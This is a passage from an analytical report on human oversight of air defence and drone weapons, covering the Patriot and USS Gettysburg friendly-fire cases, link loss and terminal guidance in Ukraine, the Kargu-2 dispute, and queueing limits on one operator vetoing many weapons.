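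The interceptor could still be aborted after launch. An Army board judged that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. To abort in time, the director would have had to realise that the order had launched a missile, then doubt the track, and then send the command before the interceptor reached its target.

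### Rare errors among thousands of flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very accurate classifier will make serious mistakes. US Patriot units wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two shootdowns made up 18% of the units' 11 engagements. Three days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired on it.

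The same ratio makes silence on IFF poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to answer. With 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, there would be 40 silent friendly aircraft for every silent enemy missile, so a silent track would have only a 2.4% chance of being hostile. The track's speed and course can raise that figure a great deal, but only if the criteria for a hostile flight path are narrow enough to exclude a jet coming in to land.

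The board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. It also criticised the largely automatic way that crews operated Patriot, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. The change protected friendly aircraft, but it would often have left too little time to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley says the restriction took Patriot "out of the fight" and the coalition was lucky that no more missiles came.

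Requiring a crew to get permission before firing protects aircraft only if the crew holds fire when it gets no answer. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1, a short-range Russian-made system, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts relay the Iranian account that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, asked superiors for permission to fire and could not get through. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and fired.

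The Army also changed its training, using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, the Army tried a larger command post meant to give the people making firing decisions a better view of the airspace. Hawley's team found that mistaken attacks on friendly forces, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. In 2017 Hawley reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

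After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

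*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, traces the problem back to the designers and argues that the Pentagon and its contractors usually let operators test software only when it is too late to change the design. It quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Hawley's 2007 report supports this argument, since earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks but little of that information reached the crews. An operator who has never heard of a fault is unlikely to look for it in the last minute before a launch.

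### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea and hit one. The Navy released its investigation a year later. The ship's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles, and the captain decided to shoot. The case shows how quickly other people can correct a wrong decision once a missile is in the air, but it did not involve anyone trying to veto an autonomous weapon.

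The Gettysburg led air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On 21 December the group's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16, the data link through which ships and jets share their positions, failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been faulty for weeks. A new watch then took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new watch did not know about the IFF fault.

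The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also reports that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed on the carrier. When the two jets appeared, the crew's systems labelled them "unknown".

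At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the Gettysburg fired at the first jet. The jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected about three seconds before it struck, according to an unnamed source in The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024). Rescuers recovered both crew members.

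The second jet's crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The aircrew remembered seeing its motor burn out before it passed them and exploded in the water. It would be unsafe to count this as a successful override. The Washington Times says the missile "deactivated before impact", which might suggest that someone on the ship aborted it, but no account identifies who or what deactivated it. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, and the published accounts give no reason.

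Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty in the strike group's command centre, did not order the cruiser to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The War Zone also reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Five minutes was far too long, because the first jet was about 10 miles from the carrier. If the cruiser was a similar distance from the jet and its missile averaged 800 metres per second, the missile's flight took roughly 20 seconds, so only someone already watching the right track with an abort control within reach could have saved that aircraft. The second jet was about a minute behind, so an immediate order to cease fire might have prevented the second launch.

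The aircrews had the best information, since they could see the missiles coming and knew their own aircraft were not hostile, but they had no control over the missiles. The people who could stop the attack were looking at symbols labelled "unknown", and the warning had to reach them by voice through a crowded command system. If the system had fired automatically, the same warning would still have had to reach someone who could veto the attack.

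The investigators found that the equipment faults did not excuse the captain's decision, which was wrong given all the information available. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning others on board did not challenge the decision strongly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

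The most useful corrections would not have required fast reactions. The outgoing watch could have told the incoming one that IFF was faulty, and the crew could have confirmed with the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. After finding that the IFF problem affected other ships, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

### The cost of holding fire

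Defenders of automatic fire reply that these inquiries show only one kind of mistake. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that the ship had observed for an hour. The jet fired two missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its captains in the region more freedom to shoot first, and the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner the following year.

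In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that struck a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a timing error in software that had run for too long without a restart. The case shows how many people one missed missile can kill, but it is not evidence against human approval, because no operator hesitated.

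Air defence crews have also had successes. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and no ballistic missile caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the Truman's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the Gettysburg's mistake. A captain who waited to be certain of every track that night might have lost a ship.

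These successes show that fast defence saves lives, but not how many of the missiles a crew would have missed if it had paused to check each one. Early claims about intercepts also deserve some caution. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40% of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the overall figure below 9%.

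Crews may reasonably fire when they are far from sure that a track is a missile. Suppose a missile will kill 37 people, the number who died on the Stark, if the ship holds fire, and that firing always stops it. If the track might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard, firing saves more lives on average whenever the chance of a missile is above 2/(37 + 2), or about 5%. If it might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, the chance must be above 290/(37 + 290), or about 89%.

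This counts every life equally and ignores the law, but it explains why a captain needs to know what else a track could be as well as how likely it is to be a missile. It also assumes that the crew must choose at once. A missile detected at 28 kilometres and flying at 250 metres per second would take almost two minutes to arrive, so the crew could spend 20 seconds asking the carrier about its aircraft and still have about a minute and a half left. If the missile were detected at 2 kilometres, it would arrive before those 20 seconds were up.

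Hawley also accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which too many missiles arrive together for operators to handle them one by one. US policy likewise makes an exception for automatic weapons that defend ships and bases against such attacks. In 2003, though, Patriot crews faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights, and in at least one of the two fatal decisions the crew had about a minute for a second look.

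## When the video or command link fails

An operator who relies on live video to stop a weapon needs one link to receive the video and another to send commands, and either can fail separately. Without video, the operator can still send an abort command but can't see whether the target is a rocket launcher or a truck carrying pipes. If only the command link fails, the operator may recognize the pipes but be unable to stop the weapon.

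A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out a signal at the receiver. A jammer near the target is usually closer to the weapon, which receives the commands, than to the operator's station, which receives the video, so it tends to cut the command link first. Its effect grows as the weapon approaches, and the operator may lose the ability to abort just as the picture becomes good enough to show a mistake.

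Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth also block radio signals, and a diving weapon drops behind them. Over flat ground, the curve of the Earth limits a radio link to about 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Suppose the operator's antenna is 10 metres high and the target is 50 kilometres away. A munition circling at 200 metres is in radio range but loses contact below about 80 metres. In a 30-degree dive at 45 metres per second, it loses contact 3.6 seconds before impact. With the camera and the 0.6-second latency of the earlier dive example, the operator's time to judge a person falls from 2.5 seconds to 0.6 seconds. A relay aircraft or a satellite would keep the link open, though a satellite adds latency.

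### Locking on before the link drops

Both armies in Ukraine use terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish an attack without either link. The pilot finds a target in the video and marks it. Software on the drone stores the image of the marked object, looks for the best match in each new frame and steers towards it, even if the links drop. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that such drones can follow a moving target but still rely on a person to tell one target from another.

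*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes a strike by a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away. Mex said this would have been impossible without the guidance system. The software had also learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If Mex placed the target mark while the drone was still 2 or 3 kilometres from a car, the software would adjust to the car. That helps when the car is alone on the road, but if a second vehicle is close to the mark, the software could select the wrong one.

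Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small drone that a pilot flies through its camera. The drone locks on, loses its signal and continues the attack. The Russians had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian product, so the footage is better evidence than a maker's demonstration. According to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's long-range drones similarly switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

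The pilot approves the attack by marking the target, and can then veto it only while the link lasts. US rules on lost communications also depend on whether an operator had already selected the target.

Jamming gives pilots a reason to lock on early, when the picture is still poor. With the camera from the dive example, a vehicle 2 kilometres away is about four pixels wide. By Johnson's measure, an observer needs eight pixels to tell a truck from a tank even half the time. Mex's camera may well have been better, but any pilot who locks on from far away, before jamming cuts the link, sees less detail. If the link then drops, the pilot won't see the pipes under the tarpaulin when the drone gets close enough for its camera to show them.

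Detection software also becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels in size, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. In May 2025 a Ukrainian drone maker said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The maker called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. Mex's account from six months later suggests that the better systems had improved a great deal, unless Mex and the drone maker were describing very different drones.

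### What nobody can correct afterwards

A lock can slip to another object if smoke hides the target, or if something nearby looks more like the stored image than the target now does. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 munition locking onto an armoured vehicle, then veering away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. With a working link, an operator who noticed the change might have corrected it or aborted the strike. Without a link, what the munition hits depends on what else is in the frame, which in a town could include civilian vehicles such as buses.

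The longer the drone flies without its link, the more likely its lock is to slip. Suppose a lock has a 1% chance of slipping in each second. If a drone flying at 200 kilometres per hour loses its link 500 metres from the target, the lock has about a 9% chance of slipping before impact. If the drone loses its link at 3 kilometres, the chance is 42%. Real locks don't fail at a constant rate, but smoke, trees and other vehicles are more likely to interfere during a longer flight.

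Even a perfect lock on the target doesn't protect a civilian who arrives after the link fails. The table shows how far people can move once the link is lost if the drone flies at the same speed.

| Distance to target when the link fails | Time left | Distance covered by someone walking | Distance covered by a car at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 m | 9 s | 13 m | 125 m |
| 1 km | 18 s | 25 m | 250 m |
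| 3 km | 54 s | 76 m | 750 m |

If the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from the target, the pilot has probably already seen anyone who will be on foot beside the target at impact. If the link fails at 3 kilometres, a car that was out of view at the time could be next to the target when the drone arrives. Even a working link would not have saved everyone, because an abort in the last couple of seconds comes too late.

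### Continue, circle or break off

A designer has to decide in advance what the weapon does when its link fails.

| Behaviour after link loss | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the attack | Lowest, since the weapon can still hit its target | Highest, since nobody can correct a wrong lock or react to a late arrival |
| Circle and wait for the link | The target may leave, and the enemy has longer to shoot the weapon down | Low while the weapon circles, then dependent on what it does when its battery runs low |
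| Break off | The target survives, and the army may lose the weapon as well | Lowest, though the weapon still has to come down somewhere |

Suppose 100 drones lose their links after locking on, and four of them will hit the wrong target unless they break off. If all 100 continue, they destroy 96 real targets and carry out four wrong attacks. Having them all break off prevents the four wrong attacks, including any that an operator with a working link would have missed, but it also means losing the 96 real targets, or 24 for each wrong attack prevented.

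Suppose the drones circle, and half of them regain their links before they have to give up. The operators get another look at 48 real targets and two errors. If they catch 60% of errors, as in the earlier example, about one wrong attack goes ahead. The army loses the other 48 targets and prevents about three wrong attacks, or 15 targets lost for each wrong attack prevented. That is better than breaking off, but it assumes that the targets stay where they are and that the operators stop no correct attacks by mistake.

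If the link never returns, a circling weapon must eventually attack or come down. A Harop can circle for hours, but a Switchblade only for minutes. Waiting may also be useless if the jammer is on the target itself. The drone can climb out of the jammer's range and regain its link, but it will lose the link again on the next dive.

These calculations also treat link loss as an accident, although the enemy often causes it. If an army's drones always break off an attack when they lose contact, a jammer on a truck protects the truck, and the enemy has a strong incentive to put one on every vehicle. This is the best military argument for letting the drones continue the attack. The jammer would then give the truck's crew much less protection, but it would still prevent the operator from stopping a mistaken attack on a passer-by, which makes continuing dangerous on a road that civilians use.

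*Stop Saying "AI"* describes autonomy after link loss as a "fail-safe" because it lets the weapon complete its mission. Engineers usually use the word for a system that becomes harmless when part of it breaks, such as a train whose air brakes come on when a hose bursts. A drone that continues its attack after losing its link is not fail-safe in this sense.

### Control through a fibre-optic cable

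An army can also avoid radio by using a fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable as light, so radio noise can't interfere with them, and the drone can drop behind a hill without losing contact. The cable adds almost no latency, so the pilot can watch and abort until the drone can no longer turn away.

Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and the Institute for the Study of War attributes the success of fibre-optic drones partly to their simplicity. Russia used these drones effectively from mid-2024, while both sides were still struggling with onboard recognition. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now account for 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to give up human control, because it can choose a weapon that keeps the pilot connected,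 as the National Guard has for much of its short-range fighting.

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of cable, and the weight leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable can snag on trees or break, and sharp turns and doubling back make a tangle more likely. Its length limits the drone's whole flight path, not just its distance from the pilot. A drone that circles for ten minutes at 60 kilometres per hour uses up 10 kilometres of cable. The pilot can easily abort an attack, but waiting or making a second approach uses more cable, so the drone is poorly suited to long delays.

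Fibre is least practical for attacks far behind the front. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes fixed-wing drones with terminal guidance that hunt Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Civilians have often fled the closest villages, but many still live and drive further back. Longer-range drones therefore depend more on software in places where a civilian is more likely to arrive late in the attack.

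### Drones with target recognition in Ukraine

Onboard guidance spread quickly between 2025 and 2026. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). By November, Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of AI guidance systems and installed some in thousands of drones. Axe writes that FPV drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and that longer-range drones followed in 2026. Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of longer-range drones each year, but there is no reliable public count of how many carry the software.

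Most of these drones follow a target that a pilot has marked, but a smaller number appear to find their own. In spring 2025 Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day that could detect, classify and select targets without an operator's authorisation. The Institute for the Study of War, which relays these reports, says the drones flew in test groups of two to six and had a range of up to 80 kilometres. The daily rate would amount to roughly 900 to 1,500 flights a month, but the institute does not report how many drones hit anything, or what they hit.

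Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* describes what seems to be the same type of drone. Analysts who examined crashed examples concluded that it could fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres per hour and strike without human help. Wreckage is good evidence of a drone's parts and range, but weaker evidence of what its software did on a particular flight, unless investigators also recover its data.

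Ukraine's Hornet is harder to assess. The American-designed drone costs about $6,000, flies at up to 200 kilometres per hour and can travel more than 100 kilometres. Modern Ghana's *Ukraine*, a republished France 24 investigation, examined 13 videos of its strikes, nine of them from more than 80 kilometres behind the front. In many Hornet videos, a red square appears around a truck before the drone dives. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the drone can select a truck without a connection to its pilot, but that the exact role of AI is unclear. The maker, Perennial Autonomy, declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer France 24's questions.

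The red square shows that the software detected the truck, but not whether a pilot confirmed the attack. Photographs of a captured Hornet show antennas in its wings, so a pilot may have had a link for at least part of the flight. Ukrainian units also choose which videos to publish, and they have little reason to post one of a drone hitting the wrong vehicle.

The most serious documented case happened in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others of the same type. They found video cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The experts also said they could tell from the code which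 kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picks an exact target, such as a propane tank.

These experts belong to one side of the war. The Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though its reporters saw two other drones with the Nvidia computer inside. If the drone that killed them had no antenna or fibre-optic cable, nobody could have aborted the attack, however clearly its camera showed the people below.

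The case is much weaker evidence of a misclassification. The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and its wreckage killed the three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). People had set the general target before launch, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports. The software may not yet have chosen a propane tank when the drone hit the wall. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the wall, but might then have attacked the petrol station that the operators had chosen.

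An older Ukrainian claim comes from one person, drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters with no link and no video had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls these statements the only evidence of soldiers killed in this way. An inspection after the attack can find a burnt truck but may not establish what the software classified it as or where the other drones went.

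Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages, according to the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Ukraine is nevertheless testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Meduza cites. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. Terminal guidance makes the rule hard to interpret, because if a pilot verifies a car from 3 kilometres away and then loses the link, the drone flies the final stage unsupervised.

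Soldiers and companies describe the software's accuracy differently. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and that the next version would match the best pilots. Hipp's figure seems to be the software's confidence score, which does not measure how often it is right. The officer had less reason to promote the software, but was describing missed targets, which leave civilians unharmed. Neither gave the share of attacks in which the software picks something it should not, which is the figure that matters most here.

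The sales material of the Ukrainian maker TAF Drones has the same gap as the ministry's claims about its long-range drones. TAF Drones advertises a module that keeps targeting precise after communication is lost, even against a moving target. *Stop Saying "AI"* questions a similar advertisement for South Korea's Cheongeom missile, whose makers trained its software on more than 800,000 images. At ordinary film speed, that is less than ten hours of footage. But the software could learn much more from 800,000 varied images than from ten hours of the same road, so it is hard to judge accuracy from the number of images without a test on unfamiliar scenes.

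The debris pile is the clearest published example of a drone with onboard guidance hitting the wrong thing in this war. The shortage of other examples is only weak evidence that the software is accurate, because a drone without a link sends no video home, the explosion may destroy its memory, and the army that launched it may never learn what it hit. Flights without a link will probably become more common. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI may be leading battlefield decisions by 2027.

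### The Kargu-2 dispute

Investigators and a manufacturer disagreed about whether a person had been in control of a weapon used in Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on fighting there a year earlier. Bode and Watts write that the panel appeared to describe the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, as a lethal autonomous weapon. According to the panel, forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias without human supervision or intervention.

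The manufacturer, STM, denied this and said that an operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions. But before the panel's report, STM had advertised the munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and using deep learning. The advertisement undermines the idea that the Kargu-2 could work only under an operator's control. It doesn't show which mode a crew used in Libya in March 2020, though, and STM may not know either, since it was not present at the attack.

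Bode and Watts point out that much of the public information about such munitions comes from sources close to their makers, who have a commercial interest in how people see them. A maker may want to sound advanced to a buyer and cautious to a UN panel. Both of STM's statements could be true if the Kargu-2 had an autonomous mode that STM did not expect crews to use for attacks.

The physical evidence in Zaporizhzhia was easier to interpret. A drone with neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable can't receive commands in flight. But an antenna doesn't prove that a person was in control, because the crew may have switched to an autonomous mode or lost the link. Video from the ground would look much the same in every case. To find out what happened, investigators would need the munition's record of its mode and the commands it received, or a copy from the control station. The attacking army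 is the most likely to hold that copy, and it may not want to share it.

Even a complete record might not end the argument. Suppose it showed that an operator marked an army truck and then lost the link, and that the munition hit a bus 40 seconds later. Although nobody had chosen the bus, the maker could point out that a person had chosen the target.

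## One operator supervising many weapons

So far in this report, the operator has watched only one munition. Armies would like each operator to supervise several, because software that flies the weapon and finds its targets leaves a person with little to do between attacks. But an operator can examine only one video feed closely at a time. If a second munition selects a target while the operator is studying the truck with the pipes, the operator can't check that target until they have finished with the truck. Under veto, the second munition attacks if the operator doesn't stop it in time.

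### Attention as a queue

Queueing theory, which planners use to decide how many clerks a bank or call centre needs, also fits this problem. The operator is the clerk, and each attack is a customer waiting for a check. The share of the operator's time that the checks take up is called the load:

load = number of weapons × seconds per check / seconds between decisions from each weapon

Suppose each weapon selects a target once a minute on average, and the operator needs an average of 8 seconds to check each one. With three weapons, checking takes 40% of the operator's time (3 × 8/60). With eight, it would take about 107%, so the weapons select targets faster than the operator can check them.

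Delays start well before that, because attacks don't arrive at even intervals. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It assumes that attacks arrive at random, that the length of a check varies randomly around its average, and that one person deals with attacks in the order they arrive. The average time from the weapon's selection of a target to the end of the check is then:

average time = seconds per check / (1 − load)

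The table compares this with a 12-second veto window, about the amount of time the operator had to judge a vehicle in the dive example.

| Weapons | Load | Average time to a finished check | Checks that take longer than 12 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13% | 9 s | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 11 s | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 13 s | 41% |
| 5 | 67% | 24 s | 61% |
| 7 | 93% | 120 s | 90% |
| 8 | 107% | Grows without limit | Almost all, once the backlog builds up |

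When one operator supervises three weapons, the average check finishes after the window for intervening has closed. With five weapons, the average check takes twice as long as the window allows, even though the operator has nothing to check for a third of the time. A commander who saw the operator idle might reasonably conclude that the operator could supervise another weapon.

The last column, calculated as e^(−12(1 − load)/8), shows that even one weapon is a problem in this model, because some checks take much longer than the 8-second average. The dive example left only 2.5 seconds to judge a person, so the average check would be too slow even if the operator watched only one weapon.

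The same delays do much less harm when the operator must approve each attack. The munition keeps circling while it waits for approval, and the army loses time, battery power and perhaps the target.

### Where the model is too harsh or too generous

The M/M/1 queue lets a weapon select a new target while its last one is still waiting for a check. If each weapon instead waits for an answer before searching again, the queue can't grow as long, and the average time falls to about 10 seconds with three weapons, 13 with five and 18 with seven. The average is then within a 12-second window for three weapons but slightly over it for five. This model suits systems where the operator must approve each attack better than those where the operator can only veto it, because a weapon under veto control doesn't wait for an answer.

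A sensible operator would also skip attacks that can no longer be stopped and check the most urgent ones first. That helps, but one person can finish at most 7.5 checks a minute if each takes 8 seconds. If 20 weapons each select a target once a minute, at least 62% of the attacks go ahead without a finished check, whatever order the operator chooses.

In other respects the model overestimates what an operator can do. It assumes that the operator never tires and immediately understands what a new feed shows. It also assumes that attacks arrive independently, but armies often plan for weapons to strike together, as the US Army did when it sent three munitions at a mock air defence site in Edge 21. If three munitions start their dives at the same moment, even an operator with no other work would finish the 8-second checks after 8, 16 and 24 seconds, and only the first would be in time.

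The operator can try to keep up by checking each target faster. To keep the average time at 12 seconds in the M/M/1 model, the average check can last at most 12/(1 + 0.2*N*) seconds, where *N* is the number of weapons. That gives 6 seconds for five weapons, 4 for ten and 2.4 for twenty. In 2.4 seconds an operator can read the label "rocket launcher" but may not find the ends of the pipes, so automation bias is likely to get worse as the number of weapons rises.

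### Operators with several drones or missiles

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approval and veto in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They controlled the drones by hand, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer act unless they vetoed it. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others. Approval had clear performance advantages over both veto and manual control. Twelve people are too few to establish which method works best, but the experiment is unusual in varying both the control method and the number of drones.

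In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain studied how many missiles one operator could handle. They had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

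The controllers decided which missile to send to which target, and the missiles flew themselves. Nobody had to judge from live video whether the computer had mislabelled a truck, so the result is not evidence that one person can veto 12 attacks.

The 70% limit is also too high for a short veto window. Such a limit may keep operators from being overwhelmed but still leave them too slow. In the queue example, an operator who is busy 70% of the time takes almost 27 seconds on average to finish a check. To bring that down to 12 seconds, the load can't exceed 33%, or two weapons.

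Earlier estimates of how many drones one person could control mostly compared the time a drone needs from its operator with the time it can operate without help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time drones spend waiting while the operator is busy with another drone, is working out what is happening, or hasn't yet realised that a drone needs help. In the paper's simulations, including these waits reduced the estimated number of drones one person could control by up to 67%.

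Most of that loss came from operators not realising that a drone needed them. Capacity fell by 36% even when the system was highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions. An operator with a veto is in much the same position. If a plan assigned five weapons to each operator, a 36% cut would reduce that to three. The problem could be worse with misclassifications than it was in the simulations, because misclassifications trigger no alarm.

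Designers sometimes propose that the software show the operator only the attacks with low confidence scores. If it flagged one attack in five, the load with five weapons would fall from 67% to 13%, and the operator would have time to look properly. But the operator could then catch only the mistakes that have low scores. If the software classifies the pipes as rocket tubes with a high score, it never shows the operator the truck.

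### Swarm trials

Some trials have put far more vehicles under one person. The largest well-documented one was OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that aimed to let small units use up to 250 small air and ground robots in cities. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team's swarm commander during the final field exercise, at a US Army urban training site.

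The researchers estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and other measurements taken during the missions. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. Adams and colleagues therefore answer yes to the question in their title.

The commander managed this by giving tasks to groups of robots, such as surveying a building, and letting the software assign the work to individual robots. Judging each attack is a different job. If 100 weapons each selected a target once a minute and every check took 8 seconds, the checks alone would keep more than 13 people constantly busy. The study measured workload and completed missions, but did not test how many wrong targets the commander would have caught.

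Swarms in combat have so far been much smaller. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones at a time. Soldiers assign the target, and the drones coordinate the timing of their strikes. The unit used three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) for a mission that would otherwise have needed nine, but that is still one person for each drone in a typical group. The report did not include a count of wrong targets or aborted attacks.

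Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that armies should stop expecting people to control each machine. They write that the human role moves from control to command as robots become more autonomous and each person has more of them. They draw on mission command, a tradition from the Prussian army in which a leader explains an operation's purpose and the risks to accept, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In their view, demanding "meaningful human control" assumes that machines have little autonomy and leads to micromanagement.

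This describes the OFFSET commander well, and the queue example supports part of the argument, since nobody can closely supervise a hundred attacks a minute. But mission command works partly because subordinates can think for themselves. A lieutenant ordered to destroy rocket launchers can see that a truck is carrying pipes and leave it alone, while a weapon whose classifier mistakes the pipes for rocket tubes will attack it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the comparison is incomplete, and answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Under their model, a commander would have to prevent most mistakes through orders given before launch.

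### Twenty seconds per name

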